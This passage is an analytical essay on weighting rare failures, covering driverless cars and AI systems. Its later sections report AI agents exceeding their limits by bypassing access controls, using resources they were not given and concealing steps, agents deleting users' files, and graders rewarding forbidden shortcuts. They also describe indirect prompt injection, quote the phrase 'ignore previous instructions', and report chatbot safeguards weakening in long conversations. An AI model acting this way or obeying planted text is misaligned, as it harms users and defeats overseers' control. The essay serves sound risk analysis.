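D = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x)/p(x)), summed over every input x.

It is zero if the distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat. In the example with two sites, spending everything on site 2 is the better plan as long as the chance that site 1 is hit stays below one half. Raising that chance from 0.2 to 0.5 takes a distance of

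0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.22 nats.

A defender who wants protection against larger changes than that should spread the money.

The same calculation works for a rare failure. Let P be its natural frequency and r the frequency it reaches under q. The change that takes the least distance multiplies the probability of every failing input by the same factor, and shrinks all the others by another common factor. The distance is then

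D = r · ln(r/P) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − P)).

For a one-in-a-million failure to reach a probability of one half, this comes to 0.5 × ln(500,000) + 0.5 × ln(0.5), or about 6.2 nats.

| Frequency that a one-in-a-million failure can reach | Distance needed, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000014 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 |
| Every time | 13.8 |

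At a distance of 6.2 nats, failure B from the earlier example can reach a probability of about 19%, although its natural frequency is one in 10¹⁵. The other failure is naturally a billion times more frequent, but the probability it can reach is only about two and a half times as high. A developer who chooses a distance this large has nearly adopted the worst case.

### What choosing a distance means

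Nobody can look up the right distance, but a developer can work out what a given distance implies. The developer first has to decide whose inputs q describes. If q describes all conversations on a service that has a billion a year, and half of them trigger the same failure, that implies 500 million failures a year, which is hard to believe. If q describes only the conversations of a single attacker who has found a working prompt, one half may be too low.

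For the service as a whole, realistic distances are tiny. The earlier estimate for failure B was that ten people a year would succeed in causing it, or one conversation in 100 million, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.00000015 nats. So anyone who sets a distance to allow for attackers is implicitly guessing how many will succeed.

Small distances can also reverse the order of repairs. Because failure B is 10,000 times as harmful as failure A, it outweighs A once it occurs more than about once in 10 billion conversations, which on this service is once in ten years. A year of logs could not rule that out. If each failure's weight is the most expected harm it could cause, the point at which B overtakes A depends heavily on which changes the measure allows:

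| Changes the measure allows | B outweighs A when |
|---|---|
| Attackers choose a share m of all inputs | m is above 1 in 10 billion |
| Any q within a given Kullback-Leibler distance | The distance is above about a billionth of a nat |
| Any q that makes no input more than k times as likely | k is above 100 billion |

The cap on k suits errors in measuring natural conditions, such as when heavy rain is ten times as common in a new city. Rain can't become 100 billion times as common, so A stays first. The share m suits attackers, who can devote all their effort to one input, however rare. The Kullback-Leibler distance gives a result close to the one for attackers, because it lets a tiny part of the traffic change almost without limit. A developer who uses it only to allow for ordinary drift may therefore set repair priorities that suit attackers instead.

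It can also exclude attackers by accident. If p(x) is zero, any q that gives x a positive probability is infinitely far from p. A developer who estimates p directly from logs gives zero probability to every prompt that nobody has sent yet, including most future jailbreaks. The developer has to assign some probability to unseen inputs first, or use a distance based on how much the text has to change.

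The Kullback-Leibler distance also does not depend on how hard a failure is to cause. Two equally rare and harmful failures get the same weight, even if anyone could cause one by asking a plain question while the other requires a string of 40 characters that nobody knows how to find. A threat model that limits the attacker's time and skill treats them differently.

### Known failures and a good average

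The measures so far each reduce a system's safety to a single number, so a large improvement in one place can offset a failure in another. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to this. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers in the US and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this, even with 30,000 fewer deaths a year.

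He calls such patterns risk hot spots. They include failures that fall mainly on a vulnerable group, failures that break traffic laws, and failures such as driving into floodwater or a closed construction area, which engineers can trace to a specific shortcoming. Some have not hurt anyone yet. A car that blocks a fire engine may leave the people waiting for help worse off, but it doesn't add to a count of injury crashes.

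Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add a legal argument. Courts judge negligence on the facts of the case, so a driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't offer a spotless record as a defence. They think a computer driver should face the same standard and the manufacturer should be held responsible.

They also show how a good net rate can hide a bad component. Suppose new self-driving cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The driving software could be making the cars more dangerous than they would be with a person at the wheel, and an engineer who looked only at the comparison with the average car would see nothing to repair. There is some evidence for this with driver-assistance systems. Koopman and Widen cite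 an analysis by Goodall, who estimated that, after adjustments, early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

Every car in a fleet also runs the same software, so a faulty update, or a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights, could make hundreds of cars fail on the same day. A forecast that treats crashes as independent will underestimate the chance of such a day, even if the average rate so far is correct.

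Koopman's alternative, taken from the economist Herbert Simon, is to look for a solution that is good enough on every requirement instead of the best possible score on one. The requirements include that the car is no more dangerous than comparable human drivers, that no identifiable group faces a substantially higher risk, that the car obeys traffic law unless it has a good reason not to, and that it has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall. Doing better than required on one doesn't make up for falling short on another. Engineers who followed this rule would first repair whatever broke a requirement, then work through the remaining failures in order of expected harm.

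The rule needs thresholds, which are hard to set. If a regulator checks 20 groups of road users, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem to face a higher risk when none does. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but leaves people exposed to any real risk for longer.

Koopman's case in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* rests partly on a forecast that people will ask of each crash whether they would have avoided it themselves. He discusses an October 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. A human driver might well have failed to brake in time, but Koopman thinks no reasonable one would have driven off with a person under the car. The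 incident effectively ended Cruise's driverless programme, which fits his forecast. But Cruise had also misled regulators about what happened, so the crash alone may not have been enough.

### The defence of net rates

The public may demand something other than what would be best for it. When a reader asked whether fewer deaths overall would justify some unusual failures, Koopman replied that society will insist on judging each incident separately, but conceded that this may not be optimal on purely utilitarian grounds.

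Delaying the cars would also lead to deaths. Suppose regulators in Koopman's imagined country kept human drivers on the road for three months while engineers repaired the fault at school crossings. The delay would spare the 2,500 children the cars would have killed in that time, but about 10,000 other people would die. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation argued against waiting for nearly perfect cars when cars slightly better than human drivers could already save lives. Koopman and Widen cite their 2017 report as the best-known statement of the opposing view.

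The same dispute came up over Waymo in January 2026. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, pointed out that self-driving cars make mistakes people wouldn't, such as driving through a crime scene where police have drawn their guns. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that he should have asked how often this happens compared with how often the cars avoid a danger that a person would not. By most of the measures the article considered, Waymo's cars endangered people 80% to 90% less often than human drivers did.

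It is fair to ask how often a strange failure happens, because such failures are easier to remember than crashes that were avoided. Waymo's figures also show no sign that its cars have shifted risk from passengers to pedestrians. According to Sataua, the company counts 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than for comparable human drivers, and 82% fewer injury crashes overall. But a smaller group, such as road workers, could still face a higher risk in places the comparison leaves out.

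A low crash rate is a reason to let the cars operate, but it doesn't justify leaving a known failure unrepaired, because the repair would lower the rate further. Defenders of net rates can agree with Koopman on this. They disagree with him about what should happen before the repair is ready, when a regulator may have to choose between tolerating the failure and stopping a service that prevents other crashes.

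### California's freeway restriction

California faced this choice in 2026, when Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The company's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 such incidents on three dates. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

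Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled all 3,871 cars able to make them. By 29 June it had given them software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car if it detected a possible one. Freeway driving had already begun to resume on 25 June. Even with the new software, three cars entered another closure on 5 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day an officer had to swerve in front of the car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles.

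The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesman attributed the decision to "recurring incursions" into zones with construction workers, vehicles and equipment, despite the corrections made after May. Waymo called the incursions "largely isolated incidents".

The department acted on specific failures rather than a crash rate. Waymo could not answer the charge with its overall record, because the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The lack of reported collisions also does not prove that the entries were harmless. The filing and the DMV's account together describe 16 entries. Even if none caused a collision, the risk could be considerable. If each entry had a 17% chance of causing one, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 did. These 16 entries,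 on four dates, are also weaker evidence than 16 independent ones, because cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure.

An analyst who weighted the failure by expected harm could have reached the same decision. The entries were frequent enough to recur within months, a collision with a road crew could kill several people, and the June repair had not worked. The analyst would also have had to estimate the harm the restriction might cause, since some passengers will take a human-driven car on the freeway instead. That estimate would be largely a guess without a freeway crash rate for Waymo.

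The restriction was also narrow. It eliminated exposure to this failure in California but left the service running on city streets, where the evidence for Waymo's safety is strongest. Waymo then chose to suspend driverless freeway rides in its other markets. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman criticises the company for not showing similar restraint in Austin, where its cars kept passing stopped school buses for weeks while the school district asked it to stop operating.

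US safety regulation generally works this way, one defect at a time. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, to ISO 26262. Koopman and Widen explain that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, applies this test mainly to individual features, through recalls. According to IIHS, the federal database of self-driving car crashes was meant primarily for tracking defects and enforcing recalls, and companies don't have to report the miles they drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

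Koopman acknowledges that regulating by defect also has a weakness. A car that drives like an average 18-year-old, slightly worse than most people in every situation, might have no single fault that a regulator could order the company to repair, so only its crash rate would reveal the danger.

Potter reports that, for freeways, the DMV wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

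## Cases that mix accident and attack

Waymo's cars have driven into closed lanes because their software didn't respond properly to traffic cones. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls his Toyota in front of the cars, traps them with cones and throws eggs at them. His method works better the more reliably the software responds to cones.

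A count of accidents would leave this man out, and a threat model written for hackers might too, since he never touches the car's electronics. To weight a failure like this, an analyst needs to know who chooses the input, what that person knows, what they gain, and whether they can repeat a success.

### Blocked and attacked cars

The man in Denver only has to know that the cars treat cones as the edge of an area they must not enter. It is less clear what he gains. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) traces his car to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service, so he may see Waymo as competition. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police attribute at least 30 incidents to him since Waymo began carrying passengers in the city in September 2026. The district attorney's office declined to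 press charges because it found no damage, and Waymo put its total costs at about $2,000.

Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 50 million miles over those three months. Thirty incidents in that distance is about 0.6 per million miles, close to the fleet's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The incidents did far less harm than the crashes. One man caused all of them in one city, so their rate could fall to zero if he lost interest. Crashes result from the unrelated mistakes of thousands of drivers, so their rate can't change that abruptly.

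Researchers have no equivalent of police crash statistics for hostile acts, and news reports suggest that a few people or events account for many of these acts. The Santa Monica Daily Press mentions a San Francisco man who faced 17 counts of vandalism in 2024 for slashing tyres on 17 Waymo cars. In Santa Monica, Waymo called the police at least six times during standoffs and unsuccessfully sought a restraining order against one protester. At the Los Angeles protests of June 2025, people smashed and burned several cars, though Fortune (2025) reports that no Waymo riders or employees were hurt. An average per million miles would be a poor estimate of the risk on a particular street that week.

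Hostile people often exploit behaviour that prevents accidents. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* discusses 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, over probably more than 100 million miles. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. The same caution can keep a car still while someone attacks it. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026) summarizes incidents in which passengers couldn't get away because the car would not drive off and nobody could override it remotely. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports that another passenger was left helpless during vandalism that summer.

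Making the cars less cautious could do more harm than the attacks. Suppose people get in the way of a fleet's cars 10 million times a year by accident and 100 times a year to trap a passenger. If the cars pushed slowly forward and hurt one in 100,000 of the people in their way, they would injure about 100 people a year to free 100 passengers, most of whom would have been unharmed anyway. A remote operator who could check the cameras and move the car would help the passengers without changing how the car responds to everyone else.

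A hostile or mischievous act can also consist entirely of ordinary inputs. Fortune (2026) describes a San Francisco prankster who arranged for 50 Waymos to be ordered to the same street. Individually, these were orders of the kind the service handles all day. An estimate that treated orders as independent would have put the probability of 50 at once on one street close to zero, because it would not have accounted for possible coordination.

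Altering signs and spoofing sensors takes more skill than placing a cone. In experiments, researchers have used stickers to make image classifiers misread stop signs, and lasers to create false readings in lidar, the sensor that measures distance with light. An attacker who only wants to stop a car gains little from these methods because a cone is easier to use, but someone who wants a crash might gain more. Engineers can count cone and vandalism incidents city by city, but few sign or sensor attacks are known, so for those they have to start from how feasible the attack is and how much damage it could do.

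### Drivers who stop watching

Drivers can make a safe system dangerous without meaning any harm. Many cars now offer Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. A driver who has used it for months without trouble may start reading messages. He chooses when to stop watching the road, but he doesn't know that the car is about to meet something it can't handle. He gains a few minutes of free time, and each uneventful journey makes the habit seem safer, so he repeats it.

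ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards in a car with no malfunction. Its scope includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the manufacturer didn't intend but could have predicted. Its introduction gives as examples a driver's lack of attention at Level 2 automation and mode confusion, in which the driver might think a function is on when it is off. Engineers can treat such misuse as a triggering condition, just as they treat low sun.

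The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, intentional alterations to how the system operates, and deliberate actions that clearly violate its intended use, which it classes as feature abuse. It therefore covers a driver who glances at a phone, but probably not one who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. But such weights may be common, especially if shops sell them for that purpose, and the resulting crashes are just as bad. An analyst estimating total harm has to include both drivers, whichever standard applies.

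Definitions also differ between organisations. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, defines misuse as any use the manufacturer or service provider didn't intend, and abuse as use by a driver who couldn't take over if necessary. By that definition, a drunk driver who relies on driver assistance is abusing it even if he hasn't altered the system.

It is also unclear which standard covers cones. A table in ISO's text assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, while ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by other people on the road. ISO 21448 seems the closer fit because the man in Denver exploits no flaw in the car's electronics and the trick is well known, but his intent is hostile. If each team of engineers assumes the other is responsible for cases like his, neither will estimate the risk.

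For drivers' misuse, natural frequency is a sensible weight, provided that testers measure it with ordinary drivers. The crash rate depends on two factors:

crashes per mile = (times the system needs help per mile) × (share of those times when the driver fails to help).

Improving the system makes it need help less often, but may make drivers more likely to fail when it does. Suppose an early version needs help once every 1,000 miles and drivers fail to give it one time in 100, causing one crash per 100,000 miles. A later version needs help only once every 10,000 miles, but drivers have come to trust it and fail one time in five. It crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as the early version. Tests with professional drivers who stay alert would not reveal this increase, because for them the later version is ten times safer.

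Courts have had to divide responsibility for such failures. In Florida in 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached down for a dropped phone, and the car ran past the end of the road and killed a young woman beside a parked vehicle. The driver was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two thirds of the blame on the driver and one third on Tesla. Blame doesn't need to be divided when failures are weighted to decide what to repair. If a better attention monitor would have prevented the crash, the crash counts in full towards the value of fitting one.

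### Text planted for other people's agents

An AI agent that searches the web for its user reads text that strangers wrote. Some of them include instructions for the agent, which is called indirect prompt injection. The user chooses the task, the agent chooses which pages to open, and the stranger chooses what the page says. The stranger usually doesn't know which agent will read the page or what its user has asked for, but one page can affect every agent that reads it, with no further work from the stranger.

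In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest measurement of how common these instructions are. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the public archive Common Crawl, collected in October 2025, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Many matches came from tutorials and articles about the technique, so they checked the matches and confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Site owners had added about 81% of the instructions themselves. Most of the rest came from outside contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, and under 2% came from users' comments.

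Two search services for internet-connected machines supplied more examples. The table gives the aims of all 15,387 instructions the team confirmed. An instruction can have more than one aim.

| Aim | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
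| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Make the AI run a harmful command (also counted under disruption) | 157 | 24 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the people who wrote this text therefore weren't trying to rob anyone. Many seem to have wanted AI companies to stop collecting their pages. But an ordinary user's agent can come across text meant for the companies' software and return nonsense, so a deliberate act aimed at a company accidentally harms the user.

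Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the planted instructions on 13 models in four page formats, asking for a summary each time. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models that received the page as plain text followed it most often, at 8%. Plain text removes the formatting that shows an instruction was hidden from human readers. In six cases a model pointed out the instruction but still followed it.

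These figures give a rough natural frequency. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks a year and read 20 randomly chosen pages for each. They would encounter a planted instruction in about one task in 6,200 and, at a 1.6% success rate, follow it in about 2,500 tasks a year. Roughly 1% of the instructions involve harmful commands or data theft, so agents would follow fewer than 30 of these a year.

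That estimate could be wrong by a factor of thousands, because neither agents nor attackers choose pages at random. An attacker can put the text in a job application or a product review, where an agent is sure to look. If dangerous instructions reached one task in 1,000 and worked 20% of the time, they would succeed 200,000 times a year. Khodayari and colleagues also point out that their scan misses pages behind a login, most wording they hadn't thought of, and sites that show the instruction only to AI agents. Their models wrote summaries and couldn't spend money or delete files, so the experiment measured whether planted text can steer a model, not how much damage a complete agent would do.

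Exposure and attack success need separate measurements because they call for different repairs. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports on 33,814 test runs with an instruction planted somewhere in the agent's surroundings. The agent read it in 53.4% of them. The failure followed in 20.4% of the runs where the agent had read the instruction, and in only 0.2% of the others. Two of the models failed equally often overall, in 10% of runs, but for different reasons:

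| Model | Read the instruction | Failed after reading it | Failed in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 44% | 22% | 10% |

The Qwen model met fewer of the planted instructions and was worse at resisting them. An attacker who made sure every agent read the instructions would raise its failure rate to about 22%, compared with 15% for the other model. An overall rate from ordinary use would hide this difference.

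Google scanned several monthly versions of the same web archive and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would double about every seven and a half months. Google's researchers found mostly pranks and experiments, with little of the sophistication of published attacks. They expect attacks to become more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attacks become cheaper to automate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

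### Users in distress

A chatbot's safeguards can also fail when the user isn't trying to defeat them. A person in a crisis may return to the same subject hundreds of times, rephrase a question the chatbot has declined, or press it to agree that things are hopeless. Each message responds to the last reply, so the same kind of feedback that makes an attacker's search effective moves the person towards a failure. But the person wants comfort or an answer, may know nothing about jailbreaks, and suffers most of the harm.

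The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had given him harmful help over months of conversations. In its November answer to the court, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to misuse of the product, including use it called unforeseeable. The standard for car makers also depends on what a manufacturer could have foreseen. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which makes this general kind of failure foreseeable, whatever a court decides about this case.

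In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate does not show how many of them received a harmful reply.

A low failure rate per message can still mean a high risk for these users. If the safeguards fail on one in 1,000 messages that touch on the subject, someone who sends five such messages has a 0.5% chance of encountering a failure, while someone who sends 200 has an 18% chance. The risk is even higher if the safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on. A developer should therefore estimate the risk per person over weeks of use, and test the chatbot in long conversations.

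In mixed cases, the effort needed to produce a failure is a poor guide to how often it will happen. A criminal may give up if a jailbreak takes 50 hours, but a lonely person may spend 50 hours with a chatbot because they want company. Making a harmful answer slower to reach might barely reduce how many people reach it, and could keep them talking longer. An account ban that stops an attacker may also cut a person in crisis off from replies urging them to get help.

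Developers can look for unknown failures of this kind in real conversations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) uses reasoning models to detect from users' responses that a chatbot has done something wrong. This works best when users object. When a chatbot confirms a user's despair, the user may thank it or stop writing, so a developer who relied on complaints would undercount the worst cases.

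### Agents that work around restrictions

Sometimes the system itself does the searching. An agent with an ordinary task may run into a restriction, try other ways to finish, and take one that its developer never authorized. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, dating from January to October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In some of them, an agent got past a control on access to data or used resources it had not been given, because this helped it complete the task.

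People assign an agent's tasks for ordinary reasons, so natural frequency describes the tasks well enough. It describes the agent's failures less well, because it assumes that they occur independently of what would make them succeed. An agent chooses its steps because they work, and it learns from error messages. If a developer blocks one route, the agent may find another, as a human attacker would.

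Worst-case weighting doesn't fit either, because an agent trying to finish a research task has no reason to prefer the most damaging option. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, offers some support. In 25 of its incidents the agent went beyond its intended scope and took some step to conceal what it had done, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR found none in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. A determined saboteur would have tried both. Later models may act differently, so the list is weak support for assuming that ordinary monitoring will always be enough.

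A more useful estimate divides the failure into stages:

failures per task = P(the task meets a restriction) × P(the agent finds a way round it) × P(the agent takes it).

Suppose one task in 100 meets a restriction, and the agent finds a workaround 2% of the time and uses half of the workarounds it finds. It then fails on one task in 10,000. If a more capable model finds a workaround 40% of the time, it fails on one task in 500. The failure rate is 20 times higher, even though users assign the same tasks and the model is no more willing to break a rule. A developer who replayed old tasks could measure this change only if the test environment contained the same restrictions and workarounds.

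Training can also raise the last factor. Developers often use one AI model to grade another's work, and a grader that fails to detect a forbidden shortcut may reward it. According to Forlini, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that this reward makes such cheating more likely next time. A shortcut that worked once can then spread to every copy of the model, even if nobody publishes it.

Published cases can't be used to estimate how often these failures happen. A company that looks harder for incidents and reports them honestly will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't. OpenAI issued the first six incident reports under its new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the transparency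 laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover these events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and that a whole malware campaign gets a single record, however many victims it has.

Similar failures reach ordinary customers. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' files and whole databases without their consent. Customer complaints can reveal such failures, but not how many tasks went well.

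Limiting what an agent can reach reduces the harm even if the developer doesn't know exactly how often the agent fails. An agent that can't alter the only copy of a database can't destroy it, whether it misreads an instruction, follows a planted one or looks for a shortcut. The developer can weight likely failures by frequency and use the worst case to decide which permissions to withhold.

### Adding accidents and attacks

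One formula can cover accidents and attacks together:

expected harm per year = U · P · h + Σ Nⱼ · wⱼ · hⱼ, summed over every attacker group j.

In the first part, U is the number of ordinary uses a year, P is the natural failure probability and h is the average harm. The second part repeats the calculation for failure B in each group, where Nⱼ is the number of people in the group, wⱼ is the share willing to spend what the attack requires, and hⱼ is the harm each of them does. The formula requires more information than the earlier choice between a storm and an attacker, where the defender only had to judge whether the chance of a strategic threat was above 0.375.

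Suppose an assistant is used a billion times a year, and one use in a million accidentally triggers a failure that does 1 unit of harm. Of 5,000 pranksters, 10% would take the trouble to cause the same failure, also doing 1 unit of harm each time. Of 50 criminals, 40% would cause it, each doing 200 units of harm. The middle column of the table adds up the harm. The last column shows the harm if someone publishes instructions, so that 60% of the pranksters and 90% of the criminals find the failure worth causing.

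| Harm per year, in units | Failure stays private | Someone publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pranksters | 500 | 3,000 |
| Criminals | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 5,500 | 13,000 |

Publication is one reason why an analyst can't always estimate the parts separately and add them up. An ordinary user may meet the failure by chance and post it as a curiosity. If each accident has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to such a post, 1,000 accidents a year give a 63% chance of at least one. Assuming for simplicity that a post comes at the start of the year, the expected harm is then

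0.37 × 5,500 + 0.63 × 13,000, or about 10,200 units.

A repair that halves the accidents also cuts the chance of publication to 39%, and expected harm falls to about 8,000 units. The repair prevents about 2,200 units of harm, only 500 of which would have come from accidents. A developer who looked at accidents alone would undervalue the repair by a factor of more than four.

Planted instructions break the addition in another way. The harm requires both an attacker who writes the text and an ordinary user whose agent reads it, so the analyst has to multiply:

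expected harm per year = (tasks per year) × (chance the agent reads the text) × (chance it follows the text) × (harm).

Putting the same events into both parts of the combined formula would count them twice. Similarly, an analyst who estimates P from all logged conversations and then adds the attacker groups counts the attackers in the logs twice.

A repair can also reduce the risk from accidents while increasing the risk from attacks. For example, better recognition of cones makes road workers safer but also makes the Denver trick more reliable. To compare versions of the software, engineers have to recalculate the sum of both risks for each version instead of just subtracting the accidents that the repair prevents.

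The mixed cases call for different measures:

| Kind of case | Measure | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who block or attack driverless cars | Incidents per mile in each city, times harm; attack feasibility for altered signs and spoofed sensors | Company and police reports, local mileage, security tests | A few people can cause most incidents and can start or stop at any time |
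| Drivers who over-trust assistance | Natural frequency with ordinary drivers, times harm | Records of drivers' attention, how often the system needs help, crash reports | Drivers' habits change as the system improves |
| Instructions planted for agents | Exposure, times the chance that the agent follows the text, times harm | Scans of the pages agents actually read, tests with skilled attackers | Attackers can move the text to where agents look, and scans miss private pages |
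| Distressed users who wear down safeguards | Risk per person over long use, times the number of such people and the harm | Whole conversations, companies' usage figures, long simulated conversations | Logs are private and often don't show what happened to the person |
| Agents that work around restrictions | Failures per task by stage, times harm, with worst-case limits on what the agent can reach | Records of tasks that met a restriction, new tests for each model | The rate can jump with a more capable model, and developers may discover incidents months late |
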